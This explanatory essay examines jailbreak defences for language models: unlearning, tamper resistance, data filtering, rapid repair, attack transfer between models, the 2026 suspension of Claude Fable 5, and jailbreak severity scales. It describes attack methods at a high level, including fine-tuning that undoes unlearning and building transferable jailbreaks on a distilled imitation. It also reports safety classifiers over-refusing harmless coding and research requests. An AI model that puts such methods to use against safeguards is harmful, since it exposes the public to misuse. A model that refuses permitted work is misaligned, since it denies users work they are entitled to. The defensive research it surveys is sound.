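Developers of existing models would rather alter them than start again. Unlearning methods are meant to make a trained model forget a subject. RMU, a leading one, trains the model so that dangerous text produces activations pointing in a random direction, while activations for other text stay the same. In Rathi and Radford's test, RMU worked better than filtering before any attack, leaving the model much worse at medical text than the filtered models were. But the RMU model began to regain its ability almost as soon as fine-tuning started, whereas the filtered models relearned gradually.

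Other unlearning methods have done no better. According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers could consistently undo them within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. One explanation, from research they cite by Jain and colleagues (2023), is that fine-tuning tends to add a thin layer of new behaviour on top of abilities that remain intact, so a little more training can remove it.

Tamper-resistant training aims to prevent this. During training, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the parameters so that the fine-tuning fails. In the formula for adversarial training, Δ becomes a set of ways to retrain the model. TAR is the best-known example. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it took a lot of compute and was delicate, and because others had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent.

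An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested TAR and a similar defence, SEAM, against attacks that involve no retraining. These succeeded 16% to 97% of the time, compared with less than 10% for plain requests. The paper's countermeasure lowered the attacks' success rates, but not to the level of plain requests, and the paper concludes that a robust defence would have to eliminate the knowledge itself.

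Concept erasure in image generators has the same problem. A typical method retrains the generator so that naming a forbidden subject in a prompt no longer affects the picture. In 2023, Pham and colleagues tested seven erasure methods and found that specially constructed inputs could bring back the erased subjects without changing the generator's parameters.

### Why this cannot be done in days

The methods differ greatly in what they ask of the developer, and the cheap ones have been the easiest to undo.

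| Method | What the developer does | What a newly discovered danger requires | How it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on activations, such as Circuit Breakers | Trains a finished model further | Another round of training | Adaptive jailbreaks; fine-tuning, even on harmless text |
| Unlearning and tamper-resistant training | Trains a finished model further | Another round of training | Several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or attacks without any |
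| Filtering the training data | Checks all the data, then pretrains from scratch | A new filter and a new model | Longer fine-tuning, for about $50 if the attacker has the data; information supplied in the prompt |

Checking the data for *Deep Ignorance* took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors, and running the classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. The pretraining that has to follow is the expensive part. One of these models needed about 2.3 × 10²² operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token. At the prices and speeds that Maiwald and colleagues assume, that would cost roughly $75,000 and take ten days on the same 80 processors. This was a small research model, whereas a leading developer's pretraining can take months, with refusal training and safety tests afterwards. By contrast, Anthropic can produce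 a new safety classifier in under an hour.

The attacker's $50 is less than a thousandth of the developer's $75,000, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run several thousand more. They reply that good data may be harder to get than computing power. Producing the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would need rarer expertise. This obstacle hardly exists for viral proteins because most of the data is public, so Maiwald and colleagues suggest also controlling access to the data or the models. Their results are somewhat encouraging for controlling data, since models trained without data on a family of viruses learned little about it from other families.

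Supporters also expect filtering to hold up better in larger models. Among the protein models, the computation needed to restore the missing ability grew more than 300-fold between 35 million and 3 billion parameters, faster than the models grew. Rathi and Radford found the opposite trend in language models, where larger ones needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining. Even if the protein result holds more widely, a hundredfold increase would raise the cost of the attack only to about $8,000, which would deter a hobbyist but not a well-funded group.

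Researchers who favour filtering training data present it as one layer of defence among several. It delays people who lack the data or skill to retrain a model, and on a closed service it limits what a successful jailbreak can reveal. For an open-weight model, the filtering has to be right before release, because people who downloaded a flawed version can keep using it.

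## Does defending against known attacks protect against new ones?

Supporters of the five positions disagree first about how much repairing a defence after one attack protects against later ones. If most new attacks resemble old ones, each repair partly prepares the developer for the next attack, and fast repair is worthwhile. If each new attack exploits a different weakness, a repair stops only the attack that prompted it, and the effort would be better spent on restricting agents, filtering training data or checking the model's answers. Automated red-teaming also depends on new attacks resembling known ones, because a developer can train only against attacks that its own search has found.

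An attack can be new in three ways:

- A new wording keeps the method of a known attack and changes the text, for example by giving a role-play scene different characters.
- A new variant keeps the general strategy and changes part of the method, for example by using a different code.
- A new strategy exploits a weakness that earlier attacks did not use. When attackers first filled a model's context with invented examples of compliance, a defender's experience with role-play and codes was probably little help.

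People can disagree about whether an attack is new, and the more broadly they group attacks, the fewer will seem new. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* sorts single-message attacks into four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms. A harmful request in verse may seem like one more disguise to someone who counts families, but a new strategy to someone who counts mechanisms. The benchmark contains only attacks from existing work, so a good score on it is little evidence of protection against unpublished strategies.

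### New wordings

Developers can block almost all harmful requests that use known disguises. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, the Italian study of three Claude models, software disguised each harmful request in six fixed ways, including with ciphers, role-play templates and split-up requests. Out of 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 against Claude Fable 5 (0.04%). An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judging models, each from a different company, classified the answer as harmful.

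This supports the case for fast repair, since a defence that recognised only particular requests would have failed far more often. But the disguises were old, and outsiders don't know whether Anthropic stopped them through quick repairs or broader training. RapidResponseBench provides stronger evidence on rewording, because retraining on one example per strategy nearly eliminated new attacks of the same kind.

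### New variants, and whether known attacks are closed at all

FAR.AI's leaderboard mostly tests new versions of publicly known techniques, because Timm and colleagues expected developers to have patched the exact prompts that circulate publicly. The test covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Of the combinations of techniques that an expert chose, 77% were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain against xAI's Grok 4.5 and 46% against Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of random combinations. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted them all.

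Known techniques still work well against two of the four developers' models, Grok and Gemini. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that a universal jailbreak in Grok's weakest domain cost $24 to find. Attackers have little reason to invent new strategies for either model while new arrangements of old ones still succeed. Timm and colleagues argue that both companies could fix this with defences that competitors already use and have described publicly.

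The expert found much the same weaknesses as the random search. Across the ten pairings of these two models with five domains, random attacks did well in nearly the same pairings as the expert's attacks (a rank correlation of 0.93). The expert got better results by relying on a few effective building blocks. Fast repair works best in this situation, because a repair aimed at those few blocks could stop many combinations of them at once.

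The change from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 seems to have made the model or its filters better at protecting biology, without making them better at recognising the attacks. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 had as many universal jailbreaks as its predecessor or more. Davies describes similar differences between subjects in other models.

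The results for Anthropic and OpenAI are encouraging, but many jailbreaks could remain undiscovered. If no combination works in 1,000 random tries, the true success rate could still be about 0.3%. With 100 million possible combinations, that would mean roughly 300,000 working jailbreaks. The expert also didn't tailor the attacks to any model.

The automated grading probably made every model look somewhat safer than it was. In a check against human judgements, it missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If those errors were spread evenly, a technique would have to work on about 98% of requests for the grader to record the 75% needed to call it universal. The errors were probably not spread evenly, but some universal jailbreaks may still have been recorded as below the threshold. Grading errors are unlikely to explain the large difference between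 the developers.

### Protection that disappeared in a later version

A developer can also lose protection it once had. The Italian study compared its adaptive tree search with a method published in 2024, which uses single persuasive messages with tactics such as appeals to authority. Unanswered prompts cannot count as harmful, so the last two rows of the table leave them out.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
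|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion, answered prompts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| Tree search, answered prompts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

Fable 5's apparent advantage over Opus 4.8 against tree search came mostly from giving no answer to 44% of the prompts. Its resistance to persuasion was real, but the next version, Fable 5.1, lost most of it. The size of the drop is uncertain because the study used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1. However, a stronger attacker would probably have improved tree search by a similar factor, and tree search improved much less, so the change of attacker probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

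Other protections improved. Tree search succeeded on 10.2% of child-safety requests against Fable 5 and 5.5% against Fable 5.1. The two attacks combined succeeded in 26.7% of attempts to get help with phishing and ransomware from Opus 4.8, but in almost none against the Fable models. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable on psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attempts succeeded.

These results weaken the idea that developers steadily work through a list of known attacks. A developer that fixes a weakness by training the model has to retest the fix whenever it trains a new version. A separate safety classifier can stay in place when the model changes, although the developer may have to recalibrate it. The study did not include the filters that a company might add around these models, which might have blocked some of the successful attacks.

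### Fixed or continually renewed training attacks

How well a defence handles new variants depends partly on how the developer gathers its training attacks. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *JPU*, compared training on a fixed collection with training on one that changed as the model improved. JPU is an unlearning method that adjusts the parameters through which jailbreaks lead to harmful answers. Its collection starts with about 200 attacks. In each round:

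1. The software tests a sample of these attacks on the current model.
2. It discards attacks that the model already refuses reliably.
3. It creates altered versions of the remaining attacks.
4. The model trains on the remaining attacks and their altered versions.

Wang and colleagues compared a version that continually renewed its collection of attacks by searching for current weaknesses with a fixed version that skipped this search. They tried both with three starting collections. The first contained only attacks disguised as programming tasks, the second added attacks produced by repeatedly altering templates, and the third added strings of characters that look like nonsense. The renewed version let through substantially fewer attacks with every starting collection, including the most varied.

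The test included attacks by three methods, two of them of the template-altering type. With the first starting collection, the model had not trained on that type, so the result is some evidence that renewing the attacks helps against types outside the collection. With the other two collections, the test measured resistance to new examples of familiar types.

The comparison used only Llama 2 7B, an old and small model. On a larger mixture of about 70,000 jailbreaks, the full method reduced the attack success rate on that model from 21.2% to 4.4%, but on Llama 3 8B only from 16.4% to 12.2%. The test attacks also came from a prepared collection, so nobody adapted them to the finished defence. The result favours continual repair over a single round of training, but developers could run the same loop before release instead of waiting for outsiders to attack, as supporters of automated red-teaming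 propose.

### Do new strategies use old weaknesses?

Protection seems to fall as attacks become less familiar. Repairs in RapidResponseBench cut the success of close variants of known attacks by 93.6%, while DARWIN's training only halved the success of attack families excluded from it. The two experiments used different classifiers and attacks, so these figures show only roughly how quickly protection falls.

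Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) give the most optimistic account in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*. They accept that training against known attacks often fails against new jailbreaks, but argue that most new jailbreaks reuse skills from earlier ones. They extracted a "dictionary" of these skills from a set of known attacks and used it to reconstruct attacks outside that set. They then trained models on many combinations of the skills, and the models became more resistant to unseen jailbreaks.

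If new jailbreaks combine skills used in earlier ones, developers should train on varied combinations of those skills instead of adding each new jailbreak to a list. But a defender who can describe a new attack in terms of old skills would not necessarily have been able to predict or block it.

Other researchers looked for common mechanisms inside the models and reached different conclusions. The post *jailbreak steering generalization* describes an experiment on four small chat models. The researchers compared a model's activations with and without a jailbreak, and used the difference to steer the model away from complying. Steering with the difference calculated from one group of jailbreaks also helped prevent jailbreaks from other groups, which suggests that different strategies have some effects in common.

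*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* reports contrary evidence. Its dataset contains 10,800 jailbreak attempts by 35 methods. The researchers trained probes on a model's activations as it processed each prompt to predict whether the jailbreak would succeed. The probes were accurate for methods in their training data but did poorly on methods left out of it. The steering experiment by Chen, Wang and colleagues had a similar limitation.

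Both findings could be true if attacks begin differently but end up having similar effects. Wang and colleagues found signs of this in a model that had supposedly unlearned harmful answers. Jailbreaks and plain harmful requests activated mostly different parameters in the model's middle layers, but the paths that led to harmful answers converged towards the last layers. Their defence, JPU, also worked much better when it changed later layers. Attacks succeeded 23.1% of the time when it changed only the early layers, 10.8% when it changed the last four, and 6.5% when it changed everything from the middle onwards.

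A filter that reads prompts may need examples of each new attack strategy, while one that judges answers or late activations may need fewer. This would favour layered filters and give supporters of fast repair a reason to retrain output classifiers as well as input classifiers. An attacker can weaken this advantage by having the model disguise its answer. The evidence comes from small models, and the largest systems may process jailbreaks differently.

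### Why an attack works on several models

A new strategy matters more if it works on many companies' models. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* tested 33 jailbreak attacks on 20 open-weight models to find out what makes an attack carry over from one model to another. The researchers measured transfer from a source model to a target model as

T = (1/|A_τ|) × Σ δ(p, target)

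Here A_τ is the set of jailbreak prompts that reach a strength of at least τ on the source model, and |A_τ| is the number of prompts in it. δ measures the success of each prompt p in that set on the target model. When τ is high, T measures how well the strongest jailbreaks on the source model work on the target.

Jailbreaks were more likely to transfer when they were stronger on the source model and when the two models represented harmless prompts more similarly in their activations. To test whether similarity caused the transfer, the researchers trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests, a process called distillation. In one pair, this raised the similarity score from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that worked on the imitating model then transferred better to the model it imitated, in all three pairs and at every value of τ. An attacker could therefore develop jailbreaks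 on a private imitation without sending the original any harmful requests.

Jailbreaks that told the model to play a character transferred far more often than those that used ciphers. The researchers suggest that jailbreaks in ordinary language exploit ways of representing meaning that many models share, while a cipher exploits a quirk of one model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that attacks that directly altered a language model's activations jailbroke that model but failed on others. Users of a hosted service can't alter its activations, so developers of such services have more reason to worry about attacks through text and images.

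Related models can share weaknesses too. *One Leak Away* (2025) used the activations of a Llama 2 model to predict whether a jailbreak would also work on a version fine-tuned from it. The predictions were correct at least about 75% of the time. A company that adapts an open-weight model may therefore inherit vulnerabilities to known attacks, which it has to fix itself.

Evidence that attacks transfer between models supports both fast adaptation and investment in different defences. A jailbreak that appears on a competitor's model gives a developer early warning, so sharing reports could make fast repair more effective. However, if an attack exploits a way of representing language that many models share, one developer's extra refusal training may leave the underlying weakness in place. These experiments tested the same attack on different models, so they do not show whether a defence against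 one attack strategy will stop a different one on the same model.

### The missing experiment

In the closest existing test, *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 real jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

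They also retrained a detector every week on its own labels, without new human ones. At a false refusal rate of 0.1%, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, and it worked as well as having people label all the earlier requests each week. This is good evidence for regular repair, and it suggests that the jailbreaks people shared in 2023 changed gradually.

The method is weak against completely new strategies, because if the detector mistakes such an attack for a harmless request, it trains on its own mistake. Piet and colleagues therefore added a second system that separates a suspected jailbreak from the harmful question and tries it with other harmful questions. If the model answers those too, the system raises an alarm. This system missed more jailbreaks overall than the self-training detector, but it caught some automatically generated attacks of a kind that the detector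 had not seen.

The 5.5% probably understates how many new attacks the unchanged detector missed. Many of the test jailbreaks came from a website where users voted for the ones that worked. Piet and colleagues sampled those with more votes more often, so old but popular jailbreaks could stay in the test for months. The study also covers only jailbreaks that people wrote by hand to work in a single message, and its attackers were not trying to evade the detector. Anthropic's own test of rapid response had a similar limitation.

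A more direct experiment would freeze several defences on a particular date, then test them on strategies that people first reported afterwards. It could work like this:

1. Researchers save a copy of each defence, including a retrained classifier, a model hardened by automated red-teaming and a set of layered filters. They keep an undefended model for comparison.
2. A second copy of each defence receives repairs after every new report.
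3. For a year, people who don't know the test results sort new attacks into wordings, variants and strategies.
4. Attackers with equal budgets adapt each attack to both copies, and the researchers record attack success and false refusals.

If the frozen copies withstood new strategies, training on known attacks would generalise well and the speed of repair would matter less. If they failed but the repaired copies resisted each later strategy better than the last, the case for fast repair would be stronger. If the repaired copies kept failing against each new strategy, developers would have more reason to invest in defences that work on a different principle.

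People mostly publish attacks that succeed, so a sample drawn from published reports would make the frozen defences look weaker than they are against everything attackers try. Researchers could partly correct for this by asking red-teamers to record every new idea before testing it.

Outsiders could run the experiment now on open-weight models and classifiers, which stay the same once downloaded. Commercial services are harder to test because developers withdraw old models and can change their filters without notice. FAR.AI plans to add new techniques to its tests as attackers develop them. Testing those techniques on the July 2026 versions of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would be a useful start, but only if Anthropic and OpenAI kept the models and their filters unchanged for the testers.

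## Can defenders find and fix an attack before it does serious harm?

Any defence that learns only from earlier attacks will miss some new ones, so the damage depends partly on how long each new attack keeps working. That time includes the days before the developer notices the attack and the days spent on a fix.

### What a shorter exposure time achieves

The following formula is an illustration, with invented numbers, of how these delays affect the total harm:

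expected misuse = new attacks per month × (days to detect + days to repair) × harmful uses per day

Suppose two new attacks appear each month, and people use each one for harm three times a day while it works. If the developer takes five days to detect each attack and two more to repair the defence, there will be 2 × (5 + 2) × 3 = 42 harmful uses a month.

| Improvement | Calculation | Harmful uses per month |
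|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × (5 + 2) × 3 | 42 |
| Halve the repair time | 2 × (5 + 1) × 3 | 36 |
| Halve the detection time | 2 × (2.5 + 2) × 3 | 27 |
| Halve the number of working attacks | 1 × (5 + 2) × 3 | 21 |

Faster repair helps least here because repair already takes less time than detection. Anthropic may be in a similar position, since it expects many classifier adjustments to take one to ten days, while an unreported attack could go unnoticed for much longer. Repair was the problem at xAI, where the encrypted web page that deceived Grok still worked 77 days after Adversa AI reported it. A repair time of 77 days would raise the number of uses from 42 to 492, and halving the detection time would then prevent only 15 of them.

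Halving the number of working attacks does as much good as halving the whole exposure time. Developers who invest in stronger filters or automated red-teaming are trying to reduce that number. The better investment depends on what each improvement costs, which the formula doesn't include.

The formula also assumes that harmful use is steady. But the inventor of a jailbreak may use it rarely until somebody publishes it, and then hundreds of people might try it on the same day. A developer that watches public forums would notice the attack around then, so harmful use could peak in the days after detection. In that case, fast repair matters more than the table suggests.

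Quick repair is less effective against a patient attacker. If the two attacks a month appear at random times and each works for seven days, at least one works about 37% of the time (1 − e^(−14/30)). Someone who needs 20 days of access and hears about every new attack could get those 20 days in about 54. Quick repair would delay this person by about a month, but to stop them, the developer would also have to notice and ban them.

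### When the first use does the damage

Rapid response relies on the developer acting before much harm has built up. Peng and colleagues call this condition "low-stakes failures" and warn that quick repair may not be enough if a single harmful output can cause substantial damage. They say much depends on whether an attacker needs a long series of exchanges with the jailbroken model or only a few. If people first test a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as making the model swear, the developer may detect it before anyone tries something dangerous.

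Peng and colleagues add that monitoring works best if most people who discover jailbreaks mean no harm and use methods similar to those of malicious attackers, because the developer can then learn from the harmless majority. The developer would learn much less from a criminal group that invented its own method and kept it secret.

Help with cyberattacks can easily fail the low-stakes condition. Suppose a jailbroken model finds a serious flaw in widely used software. The developer may block the jailbreak the next day, but the attacker still knows about the flaw and can exploit it until the software's maker releases a patch and people install it. The number of harmful uses is a poor measure of the damage in such a case, because the first one may cause nearly all of it. The developer therefore has to prevent the first harmful use, through filters, refusal training or limits on what the model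 can do.

### When nobody can repair the copies

The formula also fails for open-weight models. The developer can publish a safer version, but people can keep the old one, and those copies are never repaired. In the example, 24 attacks would still work on them after a year. That count overstates how much worse the twelfth month is than the first, because an attacker with one reliable method hardly needs 23 more.

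A company that runs an open-weight model for its customers can still put a filter in front of its own copy and keep the filter up to date, but many companies may not. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by the security company Gray Swan. Its chief scientist, Zico Kolter, says companies that host such models themselves want to know that the models have reasonable protection built in. Open-weight models generally did worse in the tests. Within 15 attempts, prompt injections compromised Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon.

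### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led the US government to cut off access to a commercial model within days of its release. Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners for defensive cybersecurity.

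The dates come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and the times of day from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells administration officials that its researchers have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, about 5:30 p.m. | The White House informs Anthropic that export controls apply to both models |
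| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 worldwide |

The export controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. This was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

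Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, which makes its warning more surprising. Axios reports that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials on the Thursday evening or Friday morning. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times beforehand and that the government had not objected.

### What officials asked Anthropic to do

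Nolan (2026) reports both sides' versions of the Friday negotiations in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the administration reluctantly imposed the controls. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model.

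A source at Anthropic described a much shorter warning, telling Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. In a public statement that day, Anthropic said the government had not identified specific concerns, though the company understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5.

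In both versions, officials wanted Fable 5 taken down and Anthropic didn't take it down until the controls arrived. The versions differ on whether Anthropic had a real chance to repair the model first. A developer can't train a classifier to block a method it hasn't seen. But Anthropic evidently learned something about the method during the day, because it told the administration that the method was relatively simple and worked on other models too. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said that a fix or a pause would have prevented the controls.

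### How serious the bypass was

The parties also disagreed about the danger. Axios' sources said Amazon had reached parts of Mythos that threatened national security. An administration official added that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable.

Anthropic says that Amazon's method got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Opus 4.8, also found these vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

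That comparison matters because defenders also routinely look for vulnerabilities. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk work such as developing exploits, low-risk work that mostly helps defenders, and benign tasks such as debugging. Looking for vulnerabilities counts as low-risk if other widely available models could easily find them, and as high-risk otherwise. Fable 5's classifiers also block many low-risk requests as a safety margin. Anthropic says Amazon's method bypassed the block on some of these low-risk requests, but not the block on dangerous ones.

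Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, largely agreed. She told Axios that Amazon's researchers had asked the kinds of questions ordinary defenders ask, and that the government's response seemed out of proportion to the report. Anthropic had shown her the report, so she was not a randomly chosen reviewer, but she had long experience of vulnerability disclosure and had read the evidence.

Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the vulnerabilities in the report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what else the method might have found. A model can also find a flaw more easily if somebody points it to the right code, and Anthropic does not explain in its account how much help the other models received. The government's fear would be easier to assess if the government had published its own evidence.

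Nolan also cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's method. Semafor could not establish the basis for that suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations. If the suspicion was correct, the group had used the bypass within about three days of the model's release.

### The repair and its side effects

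Suspending the models ended the exposure about a day after Amazon's call, faster than most repairs, but it also cut off every legitimate user for more than two weeks. Anthropic trained a new safety classifier during the suspension but has not said when the classifier was ready, so the length of the suspension does not show how long the repair took.

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the method Amazon described in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered them extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure applies only to that method, so it does not show how well the classifier would stop someone who knew about the fix and changed the method to get around it.

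If Anthropic is right about the severity, the repair also prevented little harm. The system sends requests that the classifier blocks to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. That makes sense for keeping Fable 5's greater abilities out of reach, but it would be an odd response to an attack that was dangerous in itself.

The new classifier hinders ordinary programmers because it flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users had already complained that the first version of Fable 5 was too restrictive. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that Fable 5's classifier intervened when its writer asked for recent literature on jailbreaks while researching the article, and the system switched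 him to Opus 4.8. Anthropic promises to reduce such errors but has not published the new classifier's false refusal rate.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The dispute persuaded Anthropic that developers and governments needed a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

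- Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up an expert's work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth measures how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works for. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
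- Ease of weaponisation measures how little skill and effort someone who already knows the technique needs to produce a working attack.
- Discoverability measures how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, while one that took a specialist months to find or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential scores zero.

The sum of these scores places the jailbreak at one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the initial level but never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already revealed an important new vulnerability, or if it exploits something so basic to the model that a fix will take a long time.

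A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores would have been. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software. The example assumes that no other tool could find Log4Shell in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been severe then. Today the vulnerability is public and every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak scores zero for capability gain.

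By this reasoning, Amazon's bypass would probably rate CJS-0 or close to it, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. The scale would not have settled the argument on 12 June, because the two sides disagreed about capability gain and assessors need time to test other models. However, assessors could have used it to decide what to test. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that gives so much weight to capability gain, since it had defended itself on that factor, but capability gain is also the factor most relevant to whether a jailbreak adds to the danger.

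If jailbreaks are scored against existing tools, one developer's poor protection of a powerful model may lower the scores of jailbreaks of equally powerful models elsewhere, because attackers could already get the same help from the badly protected one. The lower scores would fairly describe how much each jailbreak adds, but every developer could then call its own jailbreaks minor while the overall danger stayed high.

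### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released a similar framework in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes its four components, each scored from 0 to 3.

| Component | Lowest score (0) | Highest score (3) |
|---|---|---|
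| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | About as capable in cyberattacks as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A highly knowledgeable person has to steer the model | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Requires great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look the technique up |

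The first two scores measure severity, and the other two measure likelihood. They combine into a final rating from low to critical, and the capability gain score can set both an upper and a lower limit on that rating. For example, jailbreaking a model to flood a website with traffic would score zero for capability gain if an attacker could buy an equally good service on the black market. The Forum adds that developers should still handle a jailbreak that scores zero under their ordinary policies.

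The Forum advises against relying on version 1.0 of the framework yet. Kumari reports that the Forum is accepting comments until 21 December 2026. Like Anthropic's scale, the framework covers only cyberattacks, so developers would need another way to rate a jailbreak that produced instructions for making a biological weapon.

Software security has long used such scores. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10, and for years US government agencies based their repair deadlines on it. Resilient Cyber argues that this worked poorly because a score alone doesn't show whether attackers are using a flaw or what they could reach with it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced those deadlines with a method that accounts for more of the circumstances.

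The Resilient Cyber newsletter expects similar trouble with jailbreaks. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous against an agent that controls a company's servers than against a customer-service chatbot, yet neither framework has a separate score for the model's access to other systems. The newsletter also favours having an independent body maintain the scale, since developers would otherwise rate flaws in their own products. Its author helped to found a competing scale at the security organisation OWASP, so he is not neutral about who should maintain it, but developers would still have the conflict of interest he describes.

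A severity rating can shorten exposure time only if it makes someone act sooner. Anthropic has promised to begin deploying preliminary safeguards as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. It has not set a deadline for completing the repair at any severity level.

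### Why outsiders may not report what they find

A developer may learn of an attack from its own monitoring or from somebody else. Rich Barton-Cooper of the research programme MATS and Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, argued in AI Frontiers in August 2026 that researchers who find a dangerous jailbreak often have no safe and reliable way to report it. They describe three problems:

- Many developers have no official channel for jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta exclude them from the programmes that accept reports of ordinary security flaws.
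- Where a channel exists, researchers usually have to sign a non-disclosure agreement that can prevent them indefinitely from telling governments or other developers.
- Developers judge the severity of reports themselves, often by criteria that they do not publish, and they have a reputation to protect.

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Researchers can also face legal risk, because looking for harmful answers breaks developers' terms of use, and the usual promises not to prosecute security researchers may not cover jailbreaks.

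Google has said that fixing such problems needs long-term work across several disciplines. It relies on reporting tools inside its products, but when Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, they found they could report a single bad answer but had no way to describe a method of attack. They also dispute that repairs have to be slow. Results from RapidResponseBench support this view for close variants of known attacks, though some attacks expose problems that need a new design.

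They suggest that fear of lawsuits may encourage companies to ignore reports, because a written record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence. This is plausible, but they have no direct evidence that it explains any particular company's silence, and an overworked safety team would also leave reports unanswered.

They write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This may already be partly out of date, because Anthropic now has a public form for biological threats, though it covers only one company and one kind of weapon.

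### What bounties have changed

Bounties give people a reason to tell the developer about an attack instead of selling or publishing it. Anthropic and OpenAI pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Bounties can help developers detect an attack sooner, but only if a participant finds it before a criminal does. Participants in Anthropic's programme missed the universal jailbreak that outside experts found in the company's cascade of two classifiers.

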